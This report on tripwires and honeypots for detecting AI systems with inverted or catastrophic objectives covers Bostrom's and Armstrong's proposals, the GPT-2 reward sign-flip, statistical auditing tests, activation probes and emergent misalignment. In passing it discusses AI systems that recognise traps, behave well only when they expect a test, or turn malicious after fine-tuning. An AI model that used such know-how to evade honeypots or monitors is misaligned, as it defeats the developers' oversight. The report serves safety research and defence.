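# Tripwires and honeypots for detecting inverted or catastrophic AI objectives

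## What tripwires and honeypots are

Tripwires and honeypots are safety devices for artificial intelligence. A tripwire monitors an AI system for a sign of danger that its developers chose in advance, and stops the system when that sign appears. A honeypot is an opportunity that developers plant as bait because only a system with the wrong aims should take it. Writers on AI risk have proposed both for many purposes, but this report covers only their use to catch a system that pursues the opposite of what its developers wanted, or one that is close to causing irreversible harm.

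### A reward reversed overnight

Suppose a company is training a chatbot. The chatbot writes replies, a second program scores each one, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Helpful replies score +2, evasive ones 0 and abusive ones −3. One evening, an engineer tidying the code accidentally multiplies every score by −1 before it reaches the training program. Abusive replies now earn +3 and helpful ones −2. Training runs unattended overnight and makes the chatbot abusive as efficiently as it would have made it helpful.

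The score in this story is the *reward*, and *optimisation* is the search for whatever makes it highest. A system's *objective* is what its training or design makes it pursue. Training on a reward does not guarantee that the system ends up pursuing exactly that reward, but the reward is the developers' main way of shaping the objective. Theorists often write the objective as a *utility function*, U, which gives every outcome a number, with larger numbers for better outcomes. An optimising system picks the action with the highest expected U, the average over possible results weighted by their probabilities. If −U replaces U, the system picks the action with the lowest expected U. An objective is *inverted* when all or part of it is the negation of the intended one. The simplest cause is a *sign flip*, an error that turns a plus into a minus. OpenAI's researchers encountered one in 2019 while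 training the language model GPT-2, as the next section describes.

An inverted scorer carries as much information as a correct one, so it trains the chatbot directly toward the outcome that the developers marked as worst. With an ordinary fault, such as a scorer that emits random numbers, the chatbot learns nothing.

A chart of average reward, the obvious monitoring tool, is nearly useless for detecting a reward whose sign has been flipped. Suppose an edit flips the sign in the evening, when 70 per cent of replies are helpful, 25 per cent evasive and 5 per cent abusive. The true average score is 1.25, but the training program receives −1.25. By morning, 90 per cent of replies are abusive and the rest evasive. The true average has fallen to −2.7, but the number the training program receives, which most charts plot, has risen to +2.7. The chart climbs overnight, as it would in a healthy run.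 The only clue is the drop from 1.25 to −1.25 at the moment of the edit, and a run that starts with the error already in place has no such drop.

A tripwire has to use a measurement that isn't affected by the error it is meant to detect. For example, a separate program could ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every half hour and score the answers with an untouched copy of the scorer. This fails if the error is in the human ratings the developers used to build the scorer, because every copy will then be inverted. In that case, the check must be independent of those ratings, such as a person reading a few replies.

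### Sensor, threshold, halt

The half-hourly test becomes a tripwire once it has a sensor, a threshold, and a halt. The sensor produces a reading, here the average score on the 200 questions. The threshold defines which readings count as dangerous. The halt stops the run automatically, even if no one is awake.

The sensor, the threshold and the halt can each fail separately. A sensor can measure the wrong thing, as the reward chart does. A threshold can be too high or too low. If the true average normally varies between 1.0 and 1.5, a threshold of 1.2 will stop healthy runs every night, and a threshold of −2.5 will stop only a chatbot that is already very abusive. A threshold of about 0.5 would work. A halt can also come too late. A chatbot that no customer will use before morning can be halted at any hour of the night, but a system that is already sending orders to factories or moving money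 has to be halted much sooner.

*Tripwire*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines a tripwire as a device that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts the AI down automatically. Misalignment is a difference between the system's objective and the one its developers intended. This definition fits the reversed chatbot, but it is too narrow for the other danger, that of approaching a *catastrophic state*. A catastrophic state is a state of the world so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. A system with a good objective might move towards such a state by mistake, so the sensor would have to monitor the world as well as the system.

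A honeypot is bait that gives a system with a bad objective an opportunity to act on it, at a time and place the developers chose, where a sensor can easily detect the violation. Ordinary work rarely provides that opportunity, because the tasks are routine and the useful answer also serves the system's own ends, so watching the system work reveals little. Good bait gives a system with a bad objective a strong reason to take it, while a system with the intended objective has no reason to. If either condition isn't met, the result means little. Developers may simply log which systems take the bait, or they can connect the honeypot to a halt mechanism, making it the first stage of a tripwire.

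### Bostrom's account and its forerunners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. He classed tripwires as one of his "capability control methods", which limit what an AI can do rather than shape what it pursues. *Superintelligence 13* (Grace, 2014), a post for a reading group on the book, describes tripwires as secret tests of a system's behaviour, ability or content. Any system that crosses a set limit is shut down, and honeypots are used to draw out undesirable systems.

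Behaviour tripwires are detectors placed around a confined AI to catch forbidden acts, such as trying to send radio signals or use off-limits computing resources. Bostrom's own honeypot is a behaviour tripwire. If an AI should have no interest in the internet, its designers can install a fake network port that leads only to a shutdown switch and see whether the AI tries to use it.

Ability tripwires are frequent automatic tests of an AI's skill. If the AI improves faster than expected, or approaches a skill level that the developers consider dangerous, they slow it down or pause it.

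Content tripwires monitor an AI's internal states. Any change in how the AI represents its final values could trigger a shutdown and a review. A more ambitious monitor could follow the AI's beliefs and plans and try to detect when it first intends to deceive. Bostrom doubted that this would work for every design, because some neural networks store information in ways that do not match human concepts. He suggested that this might be a reason to avoid such networks. Developers built today's leading systems with neural networks anyway, and interpreting what those networks represent has become a research field.

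The three kinds of tripwire would not work equally well on the reversed chatbot. An ability test in Bostrom's sense looks for a rise in skill, so it would miss a sign flip, which adds no new skill. A behaviour test would work if the forbidden behaviour includes what the reversed system now does. For example, a test for radio signals would not detect rude replies. A content test is the most direct because it examines the objective itself, but a monitor that reacts to changes in values would miss a system whose values were inverted from the start. Honeypots would also need different bait. A fake network port attracts a system that seeks access or resources, which are useful for many different objectives. An inverted system seeks whatever its developers ranked last, so the bait would have to resemble that.

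What developers do after a tripwire halts the system affects how they set it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers study the recordings, change the code or the surroundings, and restart, abandoning the project only if the fault goes deep. John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, described a harsher response, in which a project is "shut down and destroyed" once it crosses a tripwire. Developers can set a sensitive threshold if they expect a false alarm to delay them by a morning, but if they expect to lose the project, they will set the threshold high or disconnect the tripwire. Danaher also passes on Bostrom's worry that a team that keeps triggering its own tripwires may grow impatient and throw away the protection they gave.

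Bostrom thought tripwires were an important extra precaution during development but doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any device people can think up. Grace objected that tripwires, like confinement, only delay a dangerous AI, and someone less careful may build an unconstrained one in the meantime. She allowed that this might be too pessimistic. It probably is for an inverted objective, at least when the cause is a simple bug such as a stray minus sign, because the developers only need enough time to find the bug, fix it and start again.

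Much of this was in print before 2014. Two papers on "Oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions, had reviewed the possible controls. The longer one, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Its companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), includes a category of "checks and balances" meant to catch an oracle in the early stages of behaving dangerously and then, presumably, terminate it. These controls combine a sensor with a halt, but Armstrong does not call them tripwires or insist that the halt be automatic.

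Armstrong also uses the term "honeypots" for extra resources, extra information or the answer the oracle is seeking, placed where its instructions forbid it to go. He thought they were useful as tests for betrayal early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence. He compared the set-up to the garden of Eden, where the apple tests Adam and Eve only while they are dumb, because anyone cleverer than the gardener would recognise the trap and leave it alone.

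He put more trust in random checks. People would ask the oracle only questions they could solve themselves given time, let it answer them all, then pick a thousand answers at random and verify them exhaustively. They would pick only after it had finished, because an oracle that can work out which questions are tests may answer those differently. If all thousand answers are right, the true error rate is very probably below 0.3 per cent (by statisticians' "rule of three", which divides three by the number of checks). That is a good result for a reference service, but it still allows up to 3,000 wrong answers in a million, so it offers little assurance where a single one is unacceptable.

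Armstrong and Bostrom also differ on whether the AI should know about the tripwires. For Bostrom, a tripwire works whether or not the system understands the consequences of a forbidden act, and the tests may be secret. Armstrong counted on some deterrence, expecting the risk of being caught to push the oracle towards friendlier conduct. Developers can want both detection and deterrence, but the two conflict, since developers learn nothing about a system's objective if it behaves well only because it expects a test.

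### Devices that resemble a tripwire

An *off-switch* can halt a system but has no sensor, so somebody has to notice the problem and press it. In the chatbot story, everybody was asleep. A *content filter* has a sensor and a threshold, but it only blocks individual abusive replies and doesn't halt the system. A filter on the reversed chatbot would keep the worst replies from customers while training continued to produce more of them. If nobody counted the blocked replies, the filter could hide the symptom that would have revealed the error.

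The word "tripwire" has a second meaning in writing on AI policy. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for capabilities that should trigger burdensome safeguards. These tripwires are part of "if-then commitments", in which a company commits to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if they are not. The paper sketches six such capabilities, including advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging biological or chemical weapon, and automating AI research. One criterion is that a capability should bring either a non-trivial chance of damage above $100 billion or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion.

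A capability threshold of this kind measures what a model *could* do in anyone's hands. Crossing it is not a sign of a bad objective, because a model that did what its developers intended would still cross it once it was capable enough. A weak model with an inverted objective would never come near it. The threshold most closely resembles the ability tripwire in Bostrom's scheme. Among the safeguards that a crossed threshold might call for, Karnofsky lists a strong plan for avoiding, countering or detecting an AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, and a tripwire in the older sense could be part of such a plan. From here on, this report uses "tripwire" only in that older sense.

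### A mistake by careful people

Most proposals for monitoring AI systems assume an opponent, either a user with bad intentions or an AI that has come to work against its makers. An inverted objective can arise without either, when developers want the right thing and describe it well but make a slip. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, sorts bad outcomes by how much control the builders had, which shows where this failure belongs. He wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale.

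Gloor places the *near miss* on a spectrum between controlled AI gone bad and uncontrolled AI. In controlled AI gone bad, the builders give the AI exactly the goals they chose, but the goals are terrible, for instance because the builders want an outgroup punished. Uncontrolled AI has goals its creators never intended, or takes over the world when they never intended it to. In a near miss, people who knew the risks tried to get things right and almost did. In one of Gloor's examples, the AI's goal includes a description of human-like beings and of conditions meant to be good for them, but a programming mistake makes those conditions bad, and the AI starts filling the universe with miserable creatures. A sign flip is close to the extreme case of a near miss, since everything in the objective is correct except its direction.

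Gloor concludes that near misses, in which developers almost succeed in controlling an AI, "may be worse" than uncontrolled AI in the suffering they produce. He argues that an uncontrolled AI will probably have a goal with no direct connection to sentient beings. It might kill everyone and might cause suffering along the way, but only as a by-product. A nearly controlled AI has a goal that involves people, because its developers cared about people, and any remaining error affects that part of the goal. This argument is about possible minds, and no actual cases support it. Its strength also depends partly on whether one agrees that some futures are worse than extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, coined the term *hyperexistential risk* for the danger of such futures, and this report later covers his proposal for keeping AI designs away from them.

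Of these types of failure, tripwires are most likely to help with near misses. They have almost no chance against controlled AI gone bad, because the people who chose the terrible goal would also choose what the tripwire detects. With uncontrolled AI, often nobody thought to install one, and Gloor notes that it is hard to get a project that takes no safety precautions to adopt any safety net. He says the developers in a near miss are aware of the risks and open to safety nets, and his own suggestions include a simpler backup goal that takes over when the main one fails. These developers also have a fairly accurate description of what the system should do, which a tripwire needs most because it works by comparing that description with what the system does.

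Tripwires and honeypots are hard to calibrate because the objectives they are meant to detect are rare. A company that fights spam sees thousands of examples a day and can adjust its filter until it works. Developers looking for an inverted objective may never have seen one in a system that mattered, and they cannot wait for a first catastrophe to learn where to set the threshold. They have to choose the warning signs beforehand, based on their understanding of how an objective becomes inverted.

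## How an AI's objective can become inverted

When −U replaces an AI's objective U, the AI keeps all its knowledge and skill but uses them to make U as low as possible. This full inversion differs from having a goal unrelated to what the developers wanted, as in the usual example of the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

The table compares five possible worlds in invented units.

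| World | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| As it is now | 40 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Torment | 1 | 101 | −100 | 0 |

Suppose the developers define U as happiness minus suffering. A system that maximises U brings about a flourishing world. A paperclip maximiser kills everyone because people are made of usable material. A system with the inverted objective minimises U, so it has to keep people alive to torment them.

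Now suppose U counts only happiness, which cannot fall below zero. The inverted system minimizes happiness, so it prefers a world with no people, which scores 0, to a world of tormented people, which scores 1 because even they have an occasional good moment. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. Inverting happiness minus suffering produces such an outcome, but inverting happiness alone produces only extinction.

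Avoiding negative scores does not help. If the developers add 100 to each number in the fourth column, torment scores 0 and flourishing 200, but the inverted system still chooses torment because its choice depends only on the ranking, and the developers ranked torment last.

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik applies this to moral theories. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness and suffering, while negative utilitarianism gives priority to suffering. Both have the same worst case, so inverting an AI built on either would be equally bad. An AI built on "positive utilitarianism", which counts only happiness, would be safer to invert. Tomasik also points out that a more accurate U makes the inversion worse. For example, if campaigners persuade the developers that insects matter, an inverted AI will torment insects as well.

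### Where a sign can flip

Developers seldom write the reward by hand for qualities such as helpfulness. They show people pairs of replies, record which they prefer, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to score the preferred reply higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, still presents the method this way.

An AI's objective can become inverted as early as the preference data, where each comparison has one field for the preferred reply and one for the rejected reply. If a script reads the two fields in the wrong order, the reward model learns to score rejected replies higher, and every later step works as designed but relies on the reversed reward.

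Scattered labelling mistakes are much less harmful than systematic ones. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 90 per cent of the time. If a fault swaps one label in ten at random, A still wins in 82 per cent of the records, and with three in ten swapped, 66 per cent. The preference disappears when half the labels are wrong and reverses only beyond that. A swap confined to one subject is more dangerous. If one contractor's batch holds all the comparisons about self-harm and its fields are reversed, the reward for that subject is inverted while everything else stays correct.

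Developers can check for swapped labels by labelling a few of the same examples themselves and comparing the results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the most cheerful of four passages. Two of the researchers made the same choice about 62 per cent of the time, and a researcher and a hired labeller about 44 per cent. Random choices would match 25 per cent of the time. Careless labelling can lower agreement towards 25 per cent, but agreement well below that would suggest that the labels are swapped.

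A misplaced minus sign can also invert an objective. Training programs usually minimise a *loss*, which measures error, but they should maximise a reward. Programmers convert one into the other with a minus sign, which is easy to omit or to add twice. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues omits it from the formula for the reward model's loss, which is printed as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice. That number rises as the model improves, so a program that minimised it would train the model to score the labellers' favourites lowest. The mistake is almost certainly in the paper and not in the code, because labellers preferred the finished model's cheerful passages to the original model's 88 per cent of the time.

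Many rewards are sums, and an edit can flip the sign of one term without changing the others. In the table, happiness minus suffering would become happiness plus suffering. The flourishing world would still score 100, but torment would score 102. A chatbot whose reward is helpfulness minus a penalty for harm could go wrong in the same way. The harm term is close to zero on most requests, whatever its sign, so the chatbot would seem normal until someone asked about something dangerous.

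Errors can also arise after deployment. Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray flipping the sign of an AI's utility function. Today's neural networks do not store their objectives as a single signed number, so one corrupted bit could not cleanly reverse them. A running system is vulnerable where it still relies on an explicit score. Some systems draft several replies and send the one with the highest score. If an engineer reverses the sort order, the system will send the lowest-scoring reply instead. A system that keeps learning from its users could start learning the opposite of what was intended if someone changed the meaning of a yes/no field in a database and forgot to update the learning code.

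Tomasik thinks error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays, and he worries slightly more about human sign errors. For these he suggests sanity checks and having independent teams specify the utility function separately. He also gives a non-mathematical example from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. People now give AI systems many of their goals in ordinary language, where a missing "not" has the same effect as a missing minus sign.

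An AI can also turn harmful without a flipped sign anywhere, as in emergent misalignment, which the next section covers.

### The GPT-2 case

The best-known sign flip happened at OpenAI, while Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to continue short book excerpts in a positive and happy way. Labellers chose the best of four continuations. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative" and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train GPT-2.

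The researchers did not train on the reward model's score alone. They used

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write it, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the strength of the second term. Averaged over the model's output, log(π/ρ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original. The KL penalty keeps the text readable. In a test without it, even a reward with the correct sign led to strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

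Then a refactor, which should tidy code without changing what it does, flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers note that this would usually produce incoherent text. That is because negating all of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from the original model. It can move furthest by writing strings that the original would almost never produce, and nearly all of those are gibberish.

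But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers do not spell out the arithmetic. The likeliest reading is that the penalty picked up two minus signs, which cancelled out, leaving

−r − β log(π/ρ).

This formula trains the model to get the lowest possible score while staying close to natural English. Sexually explicit text scored lowest because the labellers had followed instructions to rate it low. The model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

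The KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent this. In the published experiments on cheerful text, the researchers adjusted β so that the model drifted from the original by a KL divergence of 10 nats. If a model writes only one category of text but otherwise matches the original, its drift depends on how rarely the original wrote that category. Ten nats is enough for the model to write only a category that the original produced once in about 22,000 attempts. Explicit passages are presumably more common than that in the output of a model trained on novels. If the faulty run allowed similar drift, the model could become completely obscene without becoming less fluent.

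The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's summary, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line on seeing a fault. Such a mechanism would have let any labeller halt the training.

Whether a cord would have worked depends on what the labellers could see. In some of the experiments, they judged the model's latest output throughout training, typically about 30 minutes after it was sampled, according to OpenAI, so they would have seen obscene text long before morning. However, the labelling system accepted only the number of the best continuation, so a labeller shown four obscene passages could not use it to report that all four were wrong. In other experiments, the researchers collected all their labels before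 training began, so nobody would have been reading the new output and a cord would have been no use.

The KL penalty that kept the text fluent is still in common use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a typical part of this training, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists fluency among the reasons for it. The 2025 paper also points out that if the original model had some chance of writing something bad, the penalty ensures that a fully trained model keeps some chance too. A single obscene reply is therefore weak evidence of a flipped sign, much weaker than a sharp rise in the share of such replies.

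### How likely is a catastrophic inversion?

GPT-2 could only write text, so its inversion hurt nobody. A reader asked in the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* whether the same mistake in a far more capable AI could cause an outcome worse than extinction.

Several commenters thought this extremely unlikely. One argued that the AI would need an accurate description of human values and a powerful, reliable way of acting on them, with only the sign wrong. An AI with a poor description would, when inverted, probably just use people as raw material. The commenter added that GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad. That is true by human standards, though the output was about as bad as that reward model could measure.

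Another commenter argued that developers would notice an inverted objective. He put the chance that a system trained from scratch on the negative of the intended objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed at "under one in a million". He had made this mistake many times himself, and usually the system failed to learn. When asked whether an inverted AI might pretend to be well behaved during training, he said he doubted it, because a system needs time to learn how to deceive, and its developers would see the fault before then.

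This argument is weaker for current AI systems, because they learn from enormous amounts of text before developers apply the reward. GPT-2 could already write fluent English before training with the flipped reward began, so it became obscene instead of failing to learn. The commenter accepted that a sign error would be more plausible in a knowledgeable system that received its goal later and took it literally, but he doubted that anyone would build one. Today's training falls somewhere in between, because the knowledge comes first but the reward changes the system's behaviour gradually, which leaves time to notice the error.

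The reader who started the discussion first put the probability at roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it tenfold after hearing these arguments. Another participant thought that even one in a million was too high for something so bad. He pointed out that the error had already happened at a major AI company, and he expected greater care in future to reduce the risk only about tenfold. The sceptic replied that his own figure partly reflected a general reluctance to state smaller probabilities, and that acting on such a number would be a case of *Pascal's mugging*, in which enormous stakes make a negligible probability seem to demand action.

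The two sides were closer than their estimates make them seem. The sceptic expected sign flips to happen again, and the worried participant expected people to catch them in time. The figure of under one in a million was the estimated chance of disaster if a flip had already occurred in one kind of system, while 1 in 30,000 was a guess at the overall chance of such a catastrophe. They disagreed more clearly about what to do. The worried participant thought an extra hour of reading the code would have caught the GPT-2 bug. The sceptic feared that campaigning about sign errors would mainly convince AI researchers that people who worry about AI risk are crazy.

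Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" than ordinary extinction, since most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone rather than do something worse. But the size of the target matters most when errors are random, and a sign flip is not. One small change could turn an AI that maximises an exact statement of human values into one that minimises them, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. An AI whose objective lacks that statement can't be inverted so easily. The likelihood of disaster therefore depends on what developers write into the objective as well as on how carefully they check the code.

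Most of the reassuring arguments are about an error that is present from the start of training and affects the whole objective. Such an error is the easiest kind to catch, provided someone reads the output. Tests run before deployment can't catch an error introduced afterwards, when the system may also be more capable and have more access to the world. An error that flips only one term of the objective may not affect ordinary behaviour at all. The GPT-2 error was total and obvious, so it is hard to estimate from that case how likely these later or partial errors are.

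Tomasik shows how even a tiny chance of inversion could matter to someone who cares mainly about suffering. Suppose the future will, by default, contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while an inverted one would try to create the physical maximum. If the chance of inversion is above one in a million, making an AI oppose suffering does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not commit to its conclusion. The one-millionth figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that an inverted AI would succeed completely.

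He also calls the full sign flip a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. He considers a near miss, similar to Gloor's example, slightly more plausible. In this case, an AI told to create happy minds has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, so the minds it creates suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would cause far less suffering than a full inversion, because the AI would not be aiming for suffering. The safest moral theory also changes, because a negative utilitarian AI would never try to fill the universe with minds, whereas a positive utilitarian one probably would.

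Tomasik argues that partial progress in giving AI human values could make a near miss more likely. The risk is about zero with no such work and zero again with perfect work, so it must peak somewhere in between. He does not know which side of the peak we are on, or whether near misses are worse overall than AIs with unrelated goals. An AI with almost the right values might avoid causing the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that risks of suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable in probability to extinction, but their claim covers every cause of such suffering, so it is little guide to the probability of sign errors in particular.

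A near miss of this sort is also harder to find than a flipped sign. Developers can check the sign by having the reward model score a few plainly good and bad replies. The AI with the faulty idea of happiness would pass a check like this because it would rank happy minds above miserable ones, and the fault would show only when someone examined the minds it was building.

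## Detecting an inverted objective from outputs and internal activity

Developers can look for an inverted objective in a system's outputs and in its internal activity while producing them. Outputs are the easier place to start, because anyone who can judge a reply can check them.

### Comparing the system's choices with people's

Suppose a chatbot picks the better reply from each of many pairs of drafts, and a person who hasn't seen its choices then judges the same pairs. The person's judgements must be new, because a script may have reversed the stored labels. A chatbot with a healthy objective might agree with the person on 70 per cent of the pairs. If that objective were inverted, the chatbot would pick the reply it would otherwise have rejected, so agreement would fall to 30 per cent.

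The healthy figure is invented but realistic. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time on a sample of 300 prompts. In *RLTHF* (2025), which combines human and AI labelling, GPT-4o matched people's preferences 74.7 per cent of the time on one dataset and 78.8 per cent on another.

The developers could fix the number of comparisons in advance and count the agreements at the end. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a quicker method, in which the tester weighs the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough. Wald wanted to reduce the number of inspections in factories, according to *Wald-Kernel* (Teng and Ertin, 2015), and medical researchers now use such tests to expose fewer patients to risky treatments.

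A healthy chatbot is 7/3 times as likely as an inverted one to produce an agreement (70% versus 30%), and an inverted chatbot is 7/3 times as likely to produce a disagreement. As the comparisons arrive, the developers track how many times as likely the results are from a healthy chatbot as from an inverted one. They multiply this ratio by 7/3 for each agreement and divide it by 7/3 for each disagreement. Suppose they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling a healthy chatbot inverted, and the same chance of calling an inverted one healthy. Under Wald's thresholds, they stop once the results so far are at least 999 times as likely from one kind of chatbot as from the other.

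One disagreement cancels one agreement, so only the lead matters. A lead of eight gives a ratio of (7/3)⁸, or about 879, which is just short of the threshold, while a lead of nine gives about 2,050. The developers declare the chatbot healthy when agreements lead by nine and inverted when disagreements lead by nine. With a healthy chatbot, the lead of agreements grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per comparison, so the test takes about 9 ÷ 0.4, or 22, comparisons on average. It takes just as many with an inverted chatbot. If the developers fixed the number of comparisons in advance and went by the majority, they would need 55 for the same error rates. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) notes that no test with the same error limits needs fewer comparisons on average than Wald's.

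Teng and Ertin also give a general formula for the expected number of comparisons. With both error rates equal to ε, it is

N ≈ (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε) ÷ D

where D is the average evidence that one comparison supplies. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that measured GPT-2's drift in the previous section, taken here between the two possible patterns of agreement. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the top of the formula is 6.89. D is 0.339, so N is about 20. The true average is 22 because the formula ignores the overshoot on the last step.

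The test works less well where people have no firm opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference. If a healthy chatbot agrees with people only 55 per cent of the time on a subject, an inverted one agrees 45 per cent of the time, and telling them apart takes about 350 comparisons. Where people choose at random, both chatbots agree with them 50 per cent of the time, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two.

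One person can make even 350 comparisons in a few hours. A total inversion, like the one that happened while OpenAI's researchers slept, is easy to detect if somebody checks.

### When only part of the objective is inverted

Now suppose that the inversion affects only 1 per cent of situations, such as requests about self-harm. The chatbot agrees with people 30 per cent of the time in those situations and 70 per cent of the time in the rest, so overall agreement is 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 30 = 69.6 per cent. By the formula, the developers would need about 180,000 comparisons to distinguish this from 70 per cent.

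| Share of situations inverted | Agreement with people | Random comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 22 |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 1,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 69.6% | 180,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69.96% | 18 million |

The number rises about a hundredfold for each tenfold cut in the share, because the evidence in one comparison shrinks with the square of the gap in agreement. Detection would be harder still in practice, because the calculation assumes that the developers know the healthy rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. In the GPT-2 project, the researchers agreed with each other far more often than with the hired labellers, so a change of labellers could easily hide a gap of 0.4 percentage points.

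Developers can reduce the number of comparisons by deliberately sampling the rare situations. If they suspect a problem with self-harm requests, they can draw every comparison from that subject, and the test needs only 22 comparisons again. Otherwise, they can sort requests into 100 subjects and test each one separately. Running 100 tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test has to be stricter. With a required lead of 14, each test averages 35 comparisons, and the chance of any false alarm across all 100 stays below 1 in 1,000. The total is 3,500 comparisons, about a fiftieth of what random sampling needs.

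A rough filter also helps. If a keyword search raises the share of sampled requests that fall in the inverted part from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, agreement in that sample is 62 per cent, and just under 500 comparisons are enough. All of this depends on guessing roughly where the fault lies. If the affected requests are spread evenly across all 100 subjects, every subject shows the same small drop and sorting by subject doesn't help.

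Wald's test also requires developers to state in advance how an inverted system would score, which they don't know when the inversion is partial. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) uses a sequential test without this requirement. A trusted version of a model and the current one receive the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates both sets of replies. A small neural network then bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by the result of each batch's bet. The auditor raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy gains on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

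Richter and colleagues tried this test on three open models from which they had removed the safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. The scorer measured toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for more heavily altered versions. Its false-alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5 per cent.

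This test detects any change in the scored behaviour, including an improvement, so a person still has to read the replies to see whether the model got better or worse. It also needs a trustworthy earlier version and a scorer unaffected by the error. A model that was inverted before the first audit would pass every later one. Because the test relies on outputs, it can also miss changes in rare behaviour, as the comparison with people can.

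### Reading a network's internal activity

A rare behaviour might leave traces inside a neural network even when it doesn't appear in the output. The network turns text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them from layer to layer until the last layer produces the next word. Researchers with access to the model can record these numbers.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2. The sum would be 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6, and with a threshold of 1 the probe would flag the text. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same and takes very little compute.

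The weights come from examples. One simple way to find them is to run the network on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a *direction*, and the weighted sum measures how far a new text moves the activations along it. A probe's accuracy depends on its examples, so one trained on crude insults may miss a polite threat.

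A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild the first network's activations from a very large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions *features*. To work out what a feature represents, they read the texts that activate it most strongly. If these are all sarcastic, researchers label the feature "sarcasm", though this interpretation can be wrong.

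To build a probe for inverted objectives, developers would need example models that have them. No collection of such models exists, but since 2025 researchers have had a reliable way to make models that look similar.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

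Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often emergent misalignment occurs in four open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and a matching version on good answers. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the replies. Between 16.67 and 35 per cent of replies from the models trained on harmful answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 per cent (one reply in 240) from those trained on good answers.

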